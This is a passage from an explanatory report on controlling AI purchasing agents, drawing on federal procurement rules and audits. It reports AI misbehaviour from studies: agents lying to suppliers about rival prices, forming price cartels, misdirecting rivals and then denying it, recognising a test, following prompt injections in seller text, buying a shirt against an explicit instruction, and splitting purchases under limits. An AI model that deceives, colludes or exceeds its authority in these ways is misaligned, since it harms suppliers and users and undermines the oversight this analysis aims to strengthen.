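- *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84%, below the best single model's 91%, though at least one model was right on 98% of the questions.
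- *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

These results come from exams and forecasts, so the figures may not apply to purchases, but they are a good reason not to assume that a second model is independent. Two copies of one model are the least independent, since whatever led the first to misread a price would probably mislead the second. Using a model from a different provider helps somewhat but may not be enough, since the three forecasting models came from three different companies.

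Two models with quite different abilities can still make the same mistake if they read the same seller's page. If the page falsely promises free returns, both can read it correctly and still be wrong. If it contains hidden instructions to add a warranty, both may follow them. The reviewer should therefore work from different evidence, such as the employee's original request, the order the merchant signed, and the price the firm paid last time. A Canadian certifier is useful for the same reason, because they can count the laptops that arrived.

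An overlapping reviewer can still be worthwhile because it costs so little. If an AI review costs 2 cents and catches half of the mistakes, it pays for itself on purchases above about $3. But if the reviewer flagged legitimate purchases as often as Yan's did, and each false alarm took the manager three minutes, it would add about 55 cents of the manager's time per purchase and raise the break-even price to about $90. The firm could use an AI reviewer to reject obvious mistakes below $200 and keep a human approver for purchases above that amount.

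### One person in every role

A consumer who uses ChatGPT Wallet asks for the product, approves the order, pays for it and opens the package. The consumer can divide this work only with the agent and the companies that handle the payment.

Some of the government's separations are unnecessary for consumers. The Public Prosecution Service forbids officials to approve transactions from which they could personally benefit, but consumers are supposed to benefit from their own purchases and have no reason to send themselves fake invoices. They can still make mistakes, and a consumer who types the wrong weekend into a request may well overlook the error again on the approval screen. A seller or a hijacked agent can also deceive them.

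Card disputes provide an outside check, but only after the purchase. ChatGPT Wallet keeps the card's existing protections for eligible disputes, such as those over a defective item. These protections may not help a user who approved a working product by mistake.

Consumers can make the decisions at different times. An agent could hold any nonrefundable purchase above $300 until the next morning, then show it to the buyer beside the original request. Buyers would still be checking their own work, but without the hurry. A couple could also require both partners to approve anything above $1,000, giving the household some of the protection a government office has. The published accounts of ChatGPT Wallet describe neither option.

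## Bad purchases made within the limits

A purchase can stay within the buyer's limits, carry a valid signature and arrive on time, and still be a mistake. In Wagman's example of the $5,000 family vacation, every merchant delivers what the agent ordered, but the agent has booked flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel that is a 40-minute trip from the beach. It has also agreed to new terms, proposed by the airline's AI agent, that no longer include checked bags.

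A program could catch the wrong flight dates by comparing them with the family's request, and the missing bags by comparing the airline's last offer with its first. The hotel error is harder to catch. Perhaps nobody gave a maximum distance from the beach because everyone assumed that a beach vacation meant staying near it.

### How officials must choose

A warrant authorizes an officer to sign a $300,000 contract but doesn't ensure that the contract is a good one. The rewritten Part 1 on the *FAR Overhaul* pages gives contracting officers "wide latitude to exercise business judgment." It also makes them responsible for treating sellers fairly and consulting specialists, and it lists competition among the system's guiding principles. Other statutes and regulations add duties, some of which apply even to the smallest purchases.

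| Duty | What it guards against | Up to the micro-purchase threshold |
|---|---|---|
| State the requirement | Buying something that nobody needs or that doesn't fit | The purchase needs an official purpose, but rarely a formal specification |
| Seek competition | Overpaying because only one seller had a chance | Not required if the buyer finds the price reasonable |
| Find the price fair and reasonable | Accepting a bad price, even the lowest one offered | Required, but the buyer's own judgment is usually enough |
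| Treat sellers impartially | Favoritism | Required, and agencies must spread purchases among qualified suppliers |
| Consult specialists | Missing a legal, technical or security problem | No general rule, though agencies often have one for software |
| Avoid conflicts of interest | Choosing what benefits the buyer personally | Required |

The requirement comes first because the other duties depend on it. It can be too vague. If an employee with back trouble asks only for "a chair," getting three quotes for the wrong chair doesn't help. It can also be too narrow. An official who wants a particular seller to win can describe that seller's product so exactly that no other qualifies. Federal law therefore requires agencies to state their needs in a way that allows competition.

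The law requires more competition for larger purchases. Above the simplified acquisition threshold, officers must use full and open competition by default, with listed exceptions. Between the micro-purchase threshold and the simplified acquisition threshold, they must seek as much competition as is practicable, and the codified FAR suggests asking at least three sellers. If only one replies, the officer can compare its price with earlier purchases, published price lists or the agency's own estimate.

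Specialists check for problems a buyer may not know to look for. The rewritten Part 1 mentions specialists in audit, law, engineering, information security and transportation. The ten-person firm probably needs their advice more for a $150 program that stores customer records than for the $1,900 laptop.

### Choosing among sellers

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, used a simulated market to measure how well AI agents choose. Each customer had an agent that searched for restaurants or contractors, exchanged messages with the sellers' agents and paid for an offer. A typical customer wanted a particular dish at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. The larger version of the market had 100 customers and 300 businesses.

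The researchers scored each purchase by its utility to the customer:

U = V × F − P

Here P is the price, and V is how much the customer values having the need met, which the researchers set at twice the average price of the items. F is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the dish costs $11 on average, so V is $22. A $10 plate at a suitable restaurant has a utility of $22 − $10 = $12. A $9 plate at a restaurant without live music has a utility of $0 − $9 = −$9. The cheaper plate is worse by $21, but any reasonable spending cap would allow both. All-or-nothing scoring is harsh for a lunch without music, but it is appropriate for flights booked for the wrong weekend.

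When the researchers gave agents the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. Agents that had to search for themselves did worse. The leading companies' models still beat a simple rule of buying from the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes, without checking for music or seating.

Longer lists of search results made the agents' choices worse. When the number of results rose from 3 to 100, total utility fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most of the models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they saw.

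The agents also strongly favored whichever seller made the first proposal, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time. Even in the mildest case, GPT-4.1 hiring contractors, the agent chose the third proposal only 13.3% of the time. A person looking for a plumber may sensibly take the first acceptable offer because waiting is a nuisance, but waiting for the other proposals would have been almost no trouble for an agent. If real agents behave this way, a printer that wants the firm's brochure order will gain more from replying instantly than from cutting its price.

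Newer models have since replaced the ones in this experiment, so the percentages may not describe current agents. Either way, waiting for several offers before comparing them is an easy precaution.

### Bargaining

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market with real goods. In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees each got a $100 budget and told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents then bargained on Slack for a week without consulting them. In the version that counted, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. On average, participants rated the deals about midway between unfair to one side and unfair to the other.

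One participant's agent bought a snowboard identical to the one they already owned. The agent had judged their taste very well, but it lacked the information that they already had the board, which a human buyer would have known.

Anthropic also ran hidden versions of the market in which some people's agents used Claude Opus 4.5 and others used Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. For the same item, Opus paid $2.45 less than Haiku as a buyer, about 12% of the $20.05 average price, and got $2.68 more as a seller. A broken folding bike sold for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on prices.

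People didn't notice the difference. On the seven-point fairness scale, they gave Opus's deals an average of 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, and 11 of them preferred what Haiku had bought and sold for them. The participants were volunteers from the company that makes the models, so the results may not generalize. Still, a firm that judges its agent by whether the deals feel fair could overpay for a long time. The gap between Opus and Haiku would matter most with suppliers who negotiate, such as printing companies, and hardly at all in shops with fixed prices.

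Buying for resale is a tougher test because later sales show whether the buyer chose well. In Anthropic's Project Vend (2025), Claude ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. It stocked up on metal cubes that employees had asked for and sold them for less than it had paid. Andon Labs, which worked with Anthropic on the shop, went on to put seven vending machines in the offices of AI and AI-adjacent companies by the time of its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). AI agents chose the stock, prices and suppliers for these machines.

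Andon Labs also runs a simulation, described in its *Vending-Bench 2*, in which an agent gets $500 and one simulated year to make as much money as it can from a vending machine. Some suppliers quote unreasonable prices or advertise one thing and deliver another, and even the honest ones bargain. The best models are good at finding low prices by negotiating persistently or switching suppliers. The score also depends on how well the agent chooses stock and sets prices, so it is only a rough measure of buying skill.

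These are average final balances, rounded to the nearest $100, from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), published in September:

| Model | Final balance |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,500 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,400 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,200 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,500 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,200 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $5,400 |

Every model in the table made a healthy profit, but there is a lot of room for improvement. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, a short guide to the test, cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000. GPT-6 Astra reached a quarter of that. (The $63,000 is a calculation, not a score that a person achieved.)

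Newer models aren't always better buyers. Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, ranked 12th in a test of running a vending machine for a year, according to the Chinese news report *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (新智元, 2026). The model bargained weakly and placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices. It also recognized the test and remembered details from the paper about it, so it suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a setup. Its low rank may therefore partly reflect how it behaves when it thinks it is being tested.

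Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, which began on November 30, tested the newest models with real money. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses, with $1,000 per business and no human help. All 15 businesses lost between $18 and $503 each, and together they made 12 sales. GPT-6.2 Astra's businesses lost the least, an average of $89, and sold nothing.

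Seventy-seven hours is too short to judge a business, since most have costs before they have customers, but the experiment is more informative about spending authority. No agent came close to the $1,000 cap, yet staying under it did not make the spending worthwhile. The agent that came out ahead did so largely by spending less.

### Lying to get a lower price

A low price can also come from dishonest bargaining. In one Vending-Bench run, Claude Opus 5.5 paid its supplier $1.35 per soda. It then told a competing supplier that it was paying $1.00, a price it had asked the first supplier for but not received. The competitor matched the false price. In another run, the agent multiplied its real prices by about 0.79 and presented the results as a previous distributor's prices.

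Andon Labs counts a false price as a lie only if the agent could see the true figure or its reasoning shows that it made the number up. By that standard, Grok 4.7 and GPT-6 Sol lied to suppliers too. GPT-6 Sol also kept goods that nobody had charged it for. GPT-6 Astra had the highest balance and never lied, so lying was not necessary for a good result.

The instructions may have encouraged this behavior, because they told the agents that only the final bank balance would count. An office manager who tells an agent to "get the lowest price you can" gives much the same instruction.

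A federal officer who invented a rival's quote would breach the duty to treat sellers fairly. A private firm has no general duty to be impartial and can favor its usual stationer. But a lie about prices can give the supplier grounds to undo the deal, and a small firm that depends on a few local suppliers would be badly hurt by a reputation for lying. The lie would never trigger the firm's limits because it makes the purchase cheaper.

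### Text that sellers write

Sellers write much of what an AI agent reads before it buys, and some will write it to influence the agent. Bansal and colleagues tested this by changing one business's description. Some versions added fake awards, invented reviews or warnings about competitors. Others contained a basic or a stronger prompt injection.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted the tactics almost completely. Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of them, but under the stronger injection the manipulative restaurant received an average of 1.6 of the 3 possible payments. Injected instructions often redirected every payment made by GPT-4o and two smaller open models. Fake awards and reviews also worked on the smaller models, and they are harder to filter out than instructions because an honest restaurant may have won real awards.

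Other buyers can also mislead an agent. In the competitive version of Vending-Bench, several agents run vending machines at the same location. Futurism reports that Claude deliberately sent its rivals to expensive suppliers, then denied it months later in the simulation.

A spending cap limits the damage from such tricks but does not make them less likely to work. If a seller's text misleads an agent into a bad purchase on a fraction q of its visits, and each bad purchase loses L dollars, the expected loss per visit is q × L, and the cap limits only L. Lowering the firm's cap from $200 to $100 would halve the most it could lose on one such purchase.

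Sellers can also adapt to the cap. If they know that many firms let agents spend up to $200 without approval, they can sell a $40 cable in a $190 "professional kit." The unnecessary $150 is a nuisance for one firm, but across 10,000 sales it would add up to $1.5 million for the seller without triggering any buyer's approval rule. A list of approved shops keeps most dishonest sellers away from the agent, but it helps less if one of those shops is a large marketplace that lets anyone list a product.

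### Who pays the provider

The hardest influence to detect may come from the agent's own provider. Suppose two printers offer equally good brochures, one for $180 and the other for $172, and the more expensive printer pays the provider 5% of each sale, or $9. The agent chooses that printer and explains that customers praise its colors. The explanation could even be true, so the firm sees no reason to complain about the extra $8 it paid.

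Wagman warns that once a provider earns money from merchants, through fees, paid placement or advertising, its agent has a conflict of interest that the user can't see. OpenAI took no cut of ChatGPT Wallet purchases at launch, but Wagman expects business models to change. The warning is based on incentives, not on measurements of what providers do. Participants in Project Deal failed to notice a price difference of about 12%, which makes it more plausible that users would miss the effects of such a conflict.

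A contracting officer who took 5% from the winning seller would be committing a crime. Federal law also bars employees from taking part in official matters that affect their own finances, or those of a spouse, minor child, business partner or prospective employer. Waivers are available, and some interests, such as small shareholdings, are exempt. An employee with a conflict normally steps aside and someone else decides.

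Wagman's proposal for providers is milder and borrows from the rules for brokers and financial advisers, who must disclose conflicts and act in the client's best interest. Providers would have to meet enforceable standards for whose interests their agents serve and how they disclose paid influence, and outsiders could check whether an agent had followed the user's mandate. Merchants could still pay providers. A complete ban on such payments, like the one for officials, would be easier to enforce, but providers would then have to charge users more or lose the income.

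The rules for companies that advise the government may be a closer model, since a provider is also a company. Under the codified FAR, a contractor generally can't evaluate its own offers, or a competitor's, without safeguards for objectivity. Applied to AI agents, this rule would require a provider that also runs a shop to have such safeguards before ranking its own products against other sellers'.

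Disclosure has to reach someone who can act on it. For the $640 chair, the approval screen could show the office manager how much the provider will earn, along with the best offer from a seller that pays the provider nothing. Nobody looks at a screen when the agent buys brochures for $180, so for purchases like that the provider's payment would have to appear as an entry in the order. The firm's software could then block the purchase or send it to a person, much as an official with a conflict of interest steps aside from a decision. This would miss payments that aren't tied to a particular sale, such as an annual advertising contract between the printer and the provider.

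An independent tester could look for the bias directly by creating two equivalent sellers, one of which pays the provider, and having the agent make 100 mock purchases. An unbiased agent should choose each seller about 50 times, with less than a 1 in 500 chance of choosing the paying seller 65 times or more. The tester would have to vary which seller replies first, or the agent's preference for early offers could look like paid influence.

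### Which duties software can check

Software can check whether an agent met a duty when there are two records to compare. Suppose the firm needs 1,000 brochures by March 20. An ordinary program can compare the quantity, paper size and delivery date in the order with those in the employee's request. It would catch an order for 100 brochures, and a similar check would have caught the problem with the family's flights.

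Competition is also easy to check, and AI agents make it much cheaper. Suppose printers' prices for the job are spread evenly between $150 and $210. The expected lowest price among n quotes is:

150 + 60 / (n + 1)

The expected price is $180 with one quote and $165 with three. If an employee paid $40 an hour needs 20 minutes to get the two extra quotes, the labor costs about $13 to save $15, which is hardly worthwhile. This is a good reason to let federal staff skip competition on micro-purchases. An agent can request two more quotes for pennies, so the firm could require three for most purchases, including small ones.

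The program should hold the quotes until all three arrive or a deadline passes, because otherwise the agent may accept the first. Getting ten quotes instead of three would lower the expected price by about another $10, but the agents in the Microsoft experiment made worse choices from longer lists. Ordinary code could remove the offers that miss a requirement and sort the rest by price before the agent sees them.

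Three quotes are weak evidence of a fair price if the agent decides whom to ask, because it could pick two expensive printers to make a favored one look cheap. The firm should choose the printers or draw them at random from an approved list. Sellers can also coordinate their prices. Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its competitive Vending-Bench games, though Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about 30 times. If AI agents set prices for all three printers, their quotes may agree because the agents coordinated. Comparing the quotes with what the firm paid last year would help, as it does for a federal officer who receives only one bid.

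A price comparison works well for toner, which has an exact product number and many sellers, but badly for a logo design, where quality varies. The program can flag a quote that is twice the price of the others, but someone has to decide whether that designer's work is worth the extra money.

Software can also partly check whether the agent is honest with suppliers. Before the agent sends an email claiming that another supplier charges $1.00, a program could search for that price among the quotes the firm has received. In the soda case, it would have found $1.35. This check couldn't catch a misleading hint that contains no number.

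The firm can also decide in advance which purchases need a specialist's advice. For instance, it could have its IT contractor review any software that stores customer records and its lawyer review any lease. These rules ensure only that someone asks for advice. It still takes judgment to decide whether the advice is good and whether a slightly cheaper product justifies ignoring it.

Defining the requirement takes the most judgment. The vacation agent could not have learned from comparing records that 40 minutes from the beach was too far, because no record contained a distance. It could have asked before booking the hotel, but only if it had recognized that the distance mattered. The ten-person firm could have its agent list the assumptions behind each unfamiliar purchase. The office manager could then read a sample of those lists every month and write requirements to replace the assumptions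 that keep proving wrong.

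## Detecting split purchases and other overreach

Some misuse shows up only when purchases are reviewed together. Suppose the ten-person firm needs five meeting-room chairs at $180 each. The $900 order needs the office manager's approval. If the AI agent places five separate orders instead, each is under the agent's $200 limit and none needs approval.

A split purchase is one purchase broken into several so that each falls under a limit. The FAR forbids federal staff from splitting a purchase to avoid the rules that apply above the micro-purchase threshold. The government has a lot of practice looking for splits because so many of its staff carry payment cards. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Misuse of Government Purchase Cards*, spending on these cards grew from $527 million in fiscal year 1993 to $19.5 billion in 2011, and many agencies failed to set up adequate safeguards.

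### How the government checks its purchase cards

The main guidance is OMB's *A Risk Management Framework for Government Charge Card Programs* (2019), Appendix B to Circular A-123. It reflects the Government Charge Card Abuse Prevention Act of 2012, which requires agencies to maintain controls against waste, fraud and abuse.

The earliest check is in the card's settings, under which the bank can refuse a charge that is too large or from the wrong category of merchant. *Audit of NARA's Purchase Card Program* (2025), by the National Archives' inspector general, reports that cardholders there can buy from booksellers, but the bank rejects a charge from a food store unless the agency has added that category to the card. These settings apply before any money moves, but the bank checks each charge separately, so it would allow all five chairs.

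After each billing cycle, the cardholder matches the charges to receipts, and an approving official other than the cardholder accepts or rejects them. Both steps must happen within 30 days of the end of the cycle, so a charge made on the first day of a monthly cycle can wait about 60 days for approval.

OMB also expects agencies to use data mining, which means searching card records for unusual patterns, such as several charges at one merchant on the same day.

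Finally, the 2012 law requires inspectors general at agencies that spend more than $10 million a year on purchase cards to assess the risks periodically and to analyze or audit transactions "as necessary." A year can therefore pass without an audit. EPA OIG's *OIG Report to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) states that the office did not audit, assess or review the Environmental Protection Agency's purchase cards in fiscal year 2025. For the same year, AbilityOne Commission OIG's *Final Evaluation Memo* rated that small agency's risk as low and concluded that an audit was not warranted.

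### Missing records and proven misuse

Most of the alarming percentages that purchase-card audits often report measure missing records. GAO's *Governmentwide Purchase Cards* (2008) asked agencies to prove that someone had authorized each sampled purchase and that someone other than the cardholder had received the goods. GAO's *Government Purchase Cards* (2017) checked 300 micro-purchases, drawn at random from more than 17 million, for a documented request, a receipt and approval of the monthly statement.

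Two recent audits are narrower. The National Archives' auditors chose 49 purchases that looked risky. VA OIG's *Audit of Pharmaceutical Purchases Made Outside the Prime Vendor Contract* (2026) examines drugs that Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) medical facilities bought by card instead of through the department's main supplier. Its auditors sampled 350 of about 660,000 purchases.

| Audit | Missing or weak records | Improper purchases or fraud |
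|---|---|---|
| GAO, 2008 | Nearly 41% of purchases, and 48% of those over $2,500, failed basic checks | Examples of fraud, but no estimate of the total |
| GAO, 2017 | 22% | About 2% improper, with little evidence of fraud |
| NARA OIG, 2025 | 11 of 49 lacked adequate proof of delivery | One split purchase, and two cases of apparent card sharing |
| VA OIG, 2026 | About 93% of open-market purchases had no evidence of price research | The audit tested controls and did not set out to measure fraud |

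The drop from 41% to 22% probably overstates the improvement. The 2017 figure covers only small purchases and leaves out the test for independent receipt of the goods. GAO separately estimated that 28% of purchases failed that test. The National Archives' figures can't be applied to its other 11,000 or so purchases that year, because the auditors picked risky ones to review.

The five improper purchases in GAO's 2017 sample were mostly mundane. One was a $2.00 charge that someone approved in error, one was a split purchase, and one was for uniform items bought by the person who needed them rather than by the cardholder. The other two had no documents, and GAO counted them as improper but could not tell whether they were fraudulent. The 2008 audit found clearer cases, including a cardholder who used a government card to join two dating services.

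The VA's 93% counts purchases with no documented price research, whether the technician compared three prices and wrote nothing down or accepted the first price. The figure doesn't mean that the VA overpaid for 93% of these purchases, but nobody can show that it got good prices either. The department's guidance gave too little detail on how to do the research. Approving officials generally made only cursory reviews and did not verify that a purchase was necessary or cost-effective.

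### When two payments are one purchase

Some splits are obvious from the card records. FEDweek describes a VA cardholder who bought 16 hospital bed cables for about $2,900, then bought another 16 from the same vendor 22 minutes later.

Other cases are harder to judge. A National Archives cardholder with a $5,000 limit paid one merchant $3,209.77 and, a minute later, $2,584.94. The auditors called this a split purchase. The charges were for moving items from two locations in Los Angeles, which might suggest two purchases, but a single truck carried everything, the merchant invoiced the charges together, and both were on the same internal purchase request.

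GAO reached the opposite conclusion about two military housing maintenance charges that a cardholder paid to one merchant on the same day. The charges were for repairs to different housing units, so GAO treated them as separate purchases. In both cases, the card data looked suspicious, and GAO used other documents to settle the matter. GAO's data mining for the 2017 report found seven possible splits, and its auditors cleared all seven.

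Staff sometimes split purchases without realizing it. According to *Review of Potential Misuse of Purchase Cards*, cardholders in a regional VA network did not clearly understand what a split purchase was. Their approving officials did not question the same routine purchases of restroom supplies year after year. By contrast, the Municipality of Anchorage's *2024 Municipal Procurement Card Review* (2026) reports several splits that got around the single-transaction limit.

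### Contracts that gather under a limit

Large datasets give better evidence on whether limits change behavior, since an audit of a few hundred purchases will find few splits. Palguta and Pertold (2017), in *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts*, studied a Czech reform of July 2006. Before the reform, public bodies had to use auctions open to any firm. Afterward, if they expected a contract to cost less than a set limit, they could choose at least five firms and invite only those to bid. The limit for construction was 20 million koruna, or about $1 million.

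The accepted version of the study, a chapter of Palguta (2016), uses data on more than 45,000 procurements from 2005 to 2010. Officials like round numbers, so contracts already clustered around each million koruna before the reform. The researchers allowed for this by comparing the number of contracts in each narrow price band before and after the reform. In the band just below the limit, the number rose by 156% for construction, 113% for goods and 182% for services. They estimate that officials manipulated about 11% of the contracts awarded under the simpler procedure.

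After the reform, construction contracts just below the limit were about three times as likely to go to firms with anonymous owners, an increase of roughly three percentage points. Anonymous ownership can hide an official's stake in the winning firm, so the increase is a reason for suspicion but not proof of corruption. The data don't cover the quality of the work. *Discretion and political favoritism* (Celis Galvez, Titl and Schotanus, 2025), a study of Czech threshold changes in 2012 and 2016, also reports a concentration of construction contracts.

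Czech officials could get under the limit without splitting purchases, because the limit applied to the contract's anticipated value, which they estimated themselves, and firms could bid more than the estimate. A search for split purchases would miss this kind of manipulation. An AI agent could get under its limit in the same way by underestimating the cost of an open-ended subscription.

The firm could look for clustering in its own records by counting purchases just below and just above $200. Suppose it finds 12 between $180 and $200 and only 3 between $200 and $220. If purchases were equally likely to fall in either range, a split at least that lopsided toward the lower range would occur by chance less than 1 time in 50. But shops price many items at $199, so the firm, like the Czech researchers, needs a comparison. It could change the limit to $170 for a few months and see whether the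 cluster moves.

### A detection rule for the firm

The firm can check for splits before each purchase. Let:

- p be the price of the proposed purchase
- K be the total of other purchases of the same kind in the past seven days
- V be the total of other purchases from the same seller in the past seven days

The software holds the purchase for approval if:

K + p > $200 or V + p > $200

Both totals include money reserved for orders still in progress. The first $180 chair passes because K and V are zero. The second brings both totals to $360, so the software holds it. The software would hold the second chair even if it came from a different shop, because both orders are for chairs.

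The approver should see the whole plan, "five chairs, $900," and the combined total should determine who approves it. Otherwise the office manager could approve six chairs one at a time and spend $1,080, a total that needs the owner's approval.

The same-seller test can easily produce false alarms. If the agent buys $85 of toner and an unrelated $140 first-aid kit from the same shop on the same day, the software holds the second order because the total is $225. A firm that buys nearly everything from one shop would trigger the rule in an average week, since $1,000 of small purchases a month is about $233 a week. The firm could limit the test to purchases on the same day, which would prevent most of these false alarms but would still hold the first-aid kit.

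The rule also misses some splits. Suppose an employee asks for a standing desk, and the agent buys a $195 frame from one shop and a $185 top from another. If the software classifies the frame as furniture parts and the top as wood products, neither total exceeds $200, and the firm has bought a $380 desk without the manager's approval.

The length of the window matters too:

| Purchases | One-day window | Seven-day window | 30-day window |
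|---|---|---|---|
| Five $180 chairs on one day | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| A $180 chair every eight days | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| $85 of toner every ten days | Allowed | Allowed | False alarm at the third order |
| Desk frame and top on one day | Missed | Missed | Missed |

A longer window catches slower splits but also holds up more routine orders. The firm could use a 30-day window for furniture and equipment, which it buys rarely, and a seven-day window for supplies that run out.

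Most alarms will probably be false, whatever the window. GAO found one split in its sample of 300, which is a very rough guide to how common splits are. At that rate, if the firm makes 300 purchases a year, it might have one split, while a rule that wrongly holds 5% of ordinary purchases would produce about 15 false alarms. At three minutes each, they would take 45 minutes of the manager's time, which seems acceptable. The same error rate on the VA's 660,000 drug purchases would produce about 33,000 false alarms, so a large buyer needs a more precise rule or a faster way to clear them.

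### Splits that nobody intended

An AI agent can split a purchase without trying to avoid approval. If five employees each ask for a chair on the same morning, the agent might treat the requests as five tasks. A shop might allow only one chair per order. Or the agent might respond to a refused $900 order by trying smaller ones, because smaller orders tend to go through.

Federal rules depend partly on intent. The FAR prohibits splitting a purchase to avoid requirements, and OMB distinguishes unauthorized purchases, which are intentional, from incorrect ones, which are mistakes. The firm would find it difficult to establish what its agent intended, but it can hold the order for the second chair without knowing, since the combined price needs approval either way.

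The cause of a split purchase matters more when the firm decides what to fix. If the shop's quantity limit caused the split, the firm need not change the agent. An agent that keeps placing smaller orders after refusals is a bigger concern, even if each case looks like an accident. OMB similarly advises that a series of apparent mistakes by a cardholder may need closer scrutiny.

A split can also span several agents. If five sub-agents buy one chair each, a check of each agent's purchases finds only a single $180 order. The firm therefore has to run the rule on the shared ledger that enforces its monthly cap. If the sub-agents come from different providers, the firm may be the only party that can see all five orders.

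The firm can run this check before paying, which is a large advantage over a federal agency. *SoK* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of payments between AI agents on blockchains, describes digital wallets that can check cumulative spending and transaction rate before approving a payment. It lists misuse under valid authorization among the unsolved problems. It also notes that even card systems adapted for AI agents process each interaction as a separate authorization. The firm therefore shouldn't rely on its card to connect five $180 charges.

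Software can also log the request behind every purchase, which many federal cardholders fail to do. The firm could then add a third total to the rule, for purchases from the same request. This would catch the standing desk, because both parts came from one request. It would also help the manager clear the toner and the first-aid kit quickly, since they came from different requests. The National Archives' auditors did much the same by hand when they found two charges on one purchase request. The firm would still need the same-kind test for the five employees who each asked for a chair.

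### The shirt the agent was told not to buy

A complete log at the firm doesn't help much if the other companies involved in a purchase can't connect their records to it. In Stuff's *An AI agent spent your money. Can anyone prove you authorised it* (2026), Aashis Luitel, who teaches artificial intelligence at the University of the Cumberlands, gives the example of a user who tells an AI agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it. The agent orders one anyway, and the user disputes the charge.

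The retailer has a record of an order from the user's account, the agent's provider has the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has the charge. All three records may be accurate, but none links the charge to the task.

The purchase can go through because the user may have given the agent access to the retailer weeks earlier. Many websites grant such access with a token, a piece of data that an application presents in place of the user's password. The token still permits checkout, and the retailer can't see that today's task excludes buying. A bank may likewise see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorized, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026), a report from a November banking conference.

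Luitel proposes linking the records through a task reference, a random identifier for one job that every company involved stores with its own record. The reference grants no authority by itself. The provider signs an authorization record that ties it to the user's account, the particular agent and the limits the user approved. For the shirt, the chain would look like this:

| Who keeps the record | What it contains |
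|---|---|
| Agent's provider | The user's original words, and the approved limits: search for 15 minutes, make no purchase, pass no purchasing power to another agent |
| Retailer | The agent, the task reference, the rule it checked, the time, and its decision to block the sale |
| Payment service | The same task reference, attached to any payment |
| User | A plain-language receipt explaining that the agent tried to check out and the retailer blocked it |

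The retailer must check the signed limits at checkout, so the chain would prevent the purchase as well as document it. If the agent passed the task to another agent, the reference and the limits would go with it. Each company would keep its records in a form that reveals later changes.

Like a mandate, the signed record can misstate what the user asked for, which is why Luitel wants the provider to preserve the original words. But the provider may be at fault, so the firm should keep its own copy of each request it gives its agent.

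The retailer also has to check a record that may lose it a sale, and some retailers may not bother unless a payment company or a law makes them. Privacy is also a problem, because even a random identifier can link someone's activity across companies. Luitel would make the reference short-lived and visible only to companies involved in the task. Those companies would still have to store it long enough to settle a dispute that begins months later.

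Google's AP2 provides part of this chain, since its mandates can serve as evidence of the limits a user approved. If a user only wanted an agent to search, the user would sign no mandate, and a retailer that required one would refuse an order from the agent. AP2 does not specify how long each company must keep its records or how anyone can retrieve them. The AI AGENT Act, a Senate bill from July 2026, would generally require agents to keep records of their actions but would not expressly require a chain that connects different companies.

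The U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology is also working on how an agent can prove its authority. In a February 2026 draft paper, it proposes starting with agents that operate inside an organization, which can monitor both the agents and the systems they use. It leaves public-facing agents, such as one that buys a shirt or a chair from an outside shop, for possible later work.

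## Who is bound when an agent exceeds its authority

If an AI agent buys a shirt its user had only asked it to find, the user may have to pay for it even if records show that the agent exceeded its instructions. When a human agent makes the purchase, the outcome depends on what kind of authority that person had, and the law protects governments much better than private buyers.

### Actual and apparent authority

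Actual authority is the power to bind the principal that the principal has given the agent. If the owner of the ten-person firm tells the office manager to buy a desk chair for up to $700, the manager has actual authority to order the $640 one. This authority normally covers small steps the job requires, such as accepting a $15 delivery charge.

An agent has apparent authority when the principal has led the seller to reasonably believe that the agent is authorized. Suppose a firm's office manager has ordered brochures from the same printer for years, in amounts up to $3,000, and the owner has always paid. The owner then privately cuts the manager's limit to $1,000, and the next day the manager orders $1,400 of brochures. The manager no longer has actual authority for that order, but the printer has no reason to suspect a change. The firm therefore owes the printer $1,400, though the owner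 can take the matter up with the manager.

The seller's belief that the agent has authority must come from something the principal did. A manager who tells a new print shop "I can sign for anything" does not create apparent authority by saying so.

### The wheat farmers who lost

Apparent authority does not bind the US government. The leading case began in March 1945, when farmers in Bonneville County, Idaho, applied to insure 460 acres of spring wheat with the government-owned Federal Crop Insurance Corporation. They told the local committee acting as the Corporation's agent that they were reseeding 400 of those acres, which had already been sown with winter wheat. The committee said the whole crop was insurable. The written application did not mention the reseeding, and the Corporation accepted it in May. In July, a drought destroyed most of the wheat.

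The Corporation refused to pay because a regulation it had published that February excluded reseeded wheat. An Idaho jury sided with the farmers, and the state's supreme court upheld the verdict, reasoning that a private insurer would have been liable in the same situation.

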